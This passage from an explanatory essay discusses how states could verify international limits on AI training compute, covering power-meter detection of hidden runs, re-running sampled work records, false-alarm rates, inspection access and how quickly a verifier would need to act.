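Whatever is left over might be a secret run. This gives the verifier an estimate of the run's size, which the rhythm can't, but it can also produce false alarms. Suppose the verifier expects training to reach 50% of the chips' peak speed, which developers commonly achieve, and an honest operator of 100,000 H100s manages only 40%. Over 90 days, the declared work would account for only 80% of the 216 million chip-hours, and the verifier could mistake the other 43 million for a secret run of about 6×10^25 FLOP. The paper suggests that the verifier could give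 the operator technical help to improve efficiency, though a rival state may not want to teach its competitor.

An operator could also claim work that it never did, so the verifier would re-run some of it. It doesn't need to re-run much:

chance of catching a false record = 1 − (1 − share of records that are false)^(number re-run)

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for customers who want to audit a company's fine-tuning and inference. In its example, a cheat has altered 10% of 1,000 blocks of work, and re-running ten blocks finds at least one altered block about 65% of the time. For a run of 10^24 FLOP at the site with 100,000 H100s, the false records might cover only 0.32% of the chip-hours. The verifier would then have to re-run about 930 randomly chosen chip-hours, less than a thousandth of 1% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one with a false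 record.

Honest work doesn't always reproduce exactly. Chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which can change the rounding, and some models handle a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it. Operators can remove much of this variation by recording their random settings and batches or by calculating with whole numbers. But even if only one re-run in 1,000 failed for an innocent reason, a verifier doing 930 re-runs per site would find at least one mismatch at about 61% of honest sites. The verifier would have to investigate each mismatch, or wait for several, before treating mismatches as evidence.

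Of these checks, re-running records comes closest to answering the legal question, because it can show which model the operator trained and with how many operations. A random sample of the records can expose a false one, but it can't include a job that the operator never recorded. Another method is needed to show that the records are complete, and a power meter is one of the few instruments that can do so without the operator's help.

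### Starting with the meter or with the work

A fast meter is cheap and simple enough for both sides to take apart, and it can point inspectors to two or three sites out of 1,400. But retrofitted instruments of this kind "cannot attest to internal information about the computation", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Cankaya expects that even knowing a model's total FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert development.

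His own design would record the work itself. Network taps would log data entering and leaving the servers, and the operator would keep the logs. The verifier would receive only a hash of each record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. The verifier could later pick records at random, and a sealed computer room on the site would re-run the recorded work and release only the agreed result. Such a system could check almost any rule about AI models, including limits on the size of a run.

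It would also need guards or cameras, control over who enters the building, and equipment that nobody has yet deployed for this purpose. Cankaya's draft aims for a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's, ideally below 1%, and installation within weeks or months, but these figures don't come from a working system. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. The UN board found that experts' estimates for verification hardware between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

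Inspectors may find it harder to get access to data centers than to get equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, until the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods instead. In the 1990s, the US pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention for fear of losing trade secrets, and AI companies would have at least as much to protect.

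What an alarm would prove depends partly on the rule. If an agreement banned all training at facilities declared for inference, a confirmed training pattern in the power data would come close to proving a breach. Under a cap on FLOP, the same pattern would prove only that training was taking place, and the verifier would have to examine the workload to tell whether it exceeded the cap. States that could get only power meters at first might therefore do well to agree on inference-only sites, even if they planned to move to a cap once they had better tools.

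### Acting before the run ends

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a series of responses to unclear evidence. The verifier first asks for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts from both sides. It then investigates the suspect site more closely and, if doubt remains, asks for access beyond what the agreement normally allows. In extreme cases, it could demand that the operator switch off the chips during the investigation, and other states could impose partial penalties.

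These steps fit the numbers fairly well. An alarm that is right 38% of the time justifies questioning the operator and visiting the site. An alarm confirmed by an independent check, which is right 91% of the time, might justify opening the operator's records. A shutdown is more expensive, at about $4.8 million a day for 100,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour. A verifier that demanded one after every unconfirmed alarm would usually be punishing a compliant operator.

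The verifier also has to decide whom to accuse. A cloud company may not know that a customer is training a model, and a government may not know what its companies are doing. One test is whether the company or government reported the problem itself, because a host government should normally notice a violation before a foreign inspector does. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, both the United States and China would receive the treaty body's monitoring data and inspection results and assess them separately. Neither country could then suppress an alarm, but the two might interpret it differently.

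All of this has to happen quickly. Against the hardest hidden runs in the simulations, the test raised an alarm within an hour in 44% of cases and within six hours in 75%. It would never have flagged 25 of the 200 runs, however long it watched. The time that a run needs to break a cap depends on how many chips the operator diverts:

| H100s diverted | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
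| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |

A run on 100,000 chips could pass the lower cap before an inspector left for the site. A run on 1,000 chips would leave a month to investigate. But if it shared the building with 99,000 other chips, its rhythm in the power data would be much fainter, and nobody has tested how long the method would take to find it. The fast detection times come from simulated runs that used 90% of a site's computing power.

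An investigation as slow as the one in 1997 would almost always fail. In ten weeks, an operator who kept training on 10,000 H100s could complete 2.4×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the higher cap in the table. An agreement would need deadlines measured in days for answering questions, admitting inspectors and handing over records. It would also have to settle in advance who may order a pause and on what evidence.
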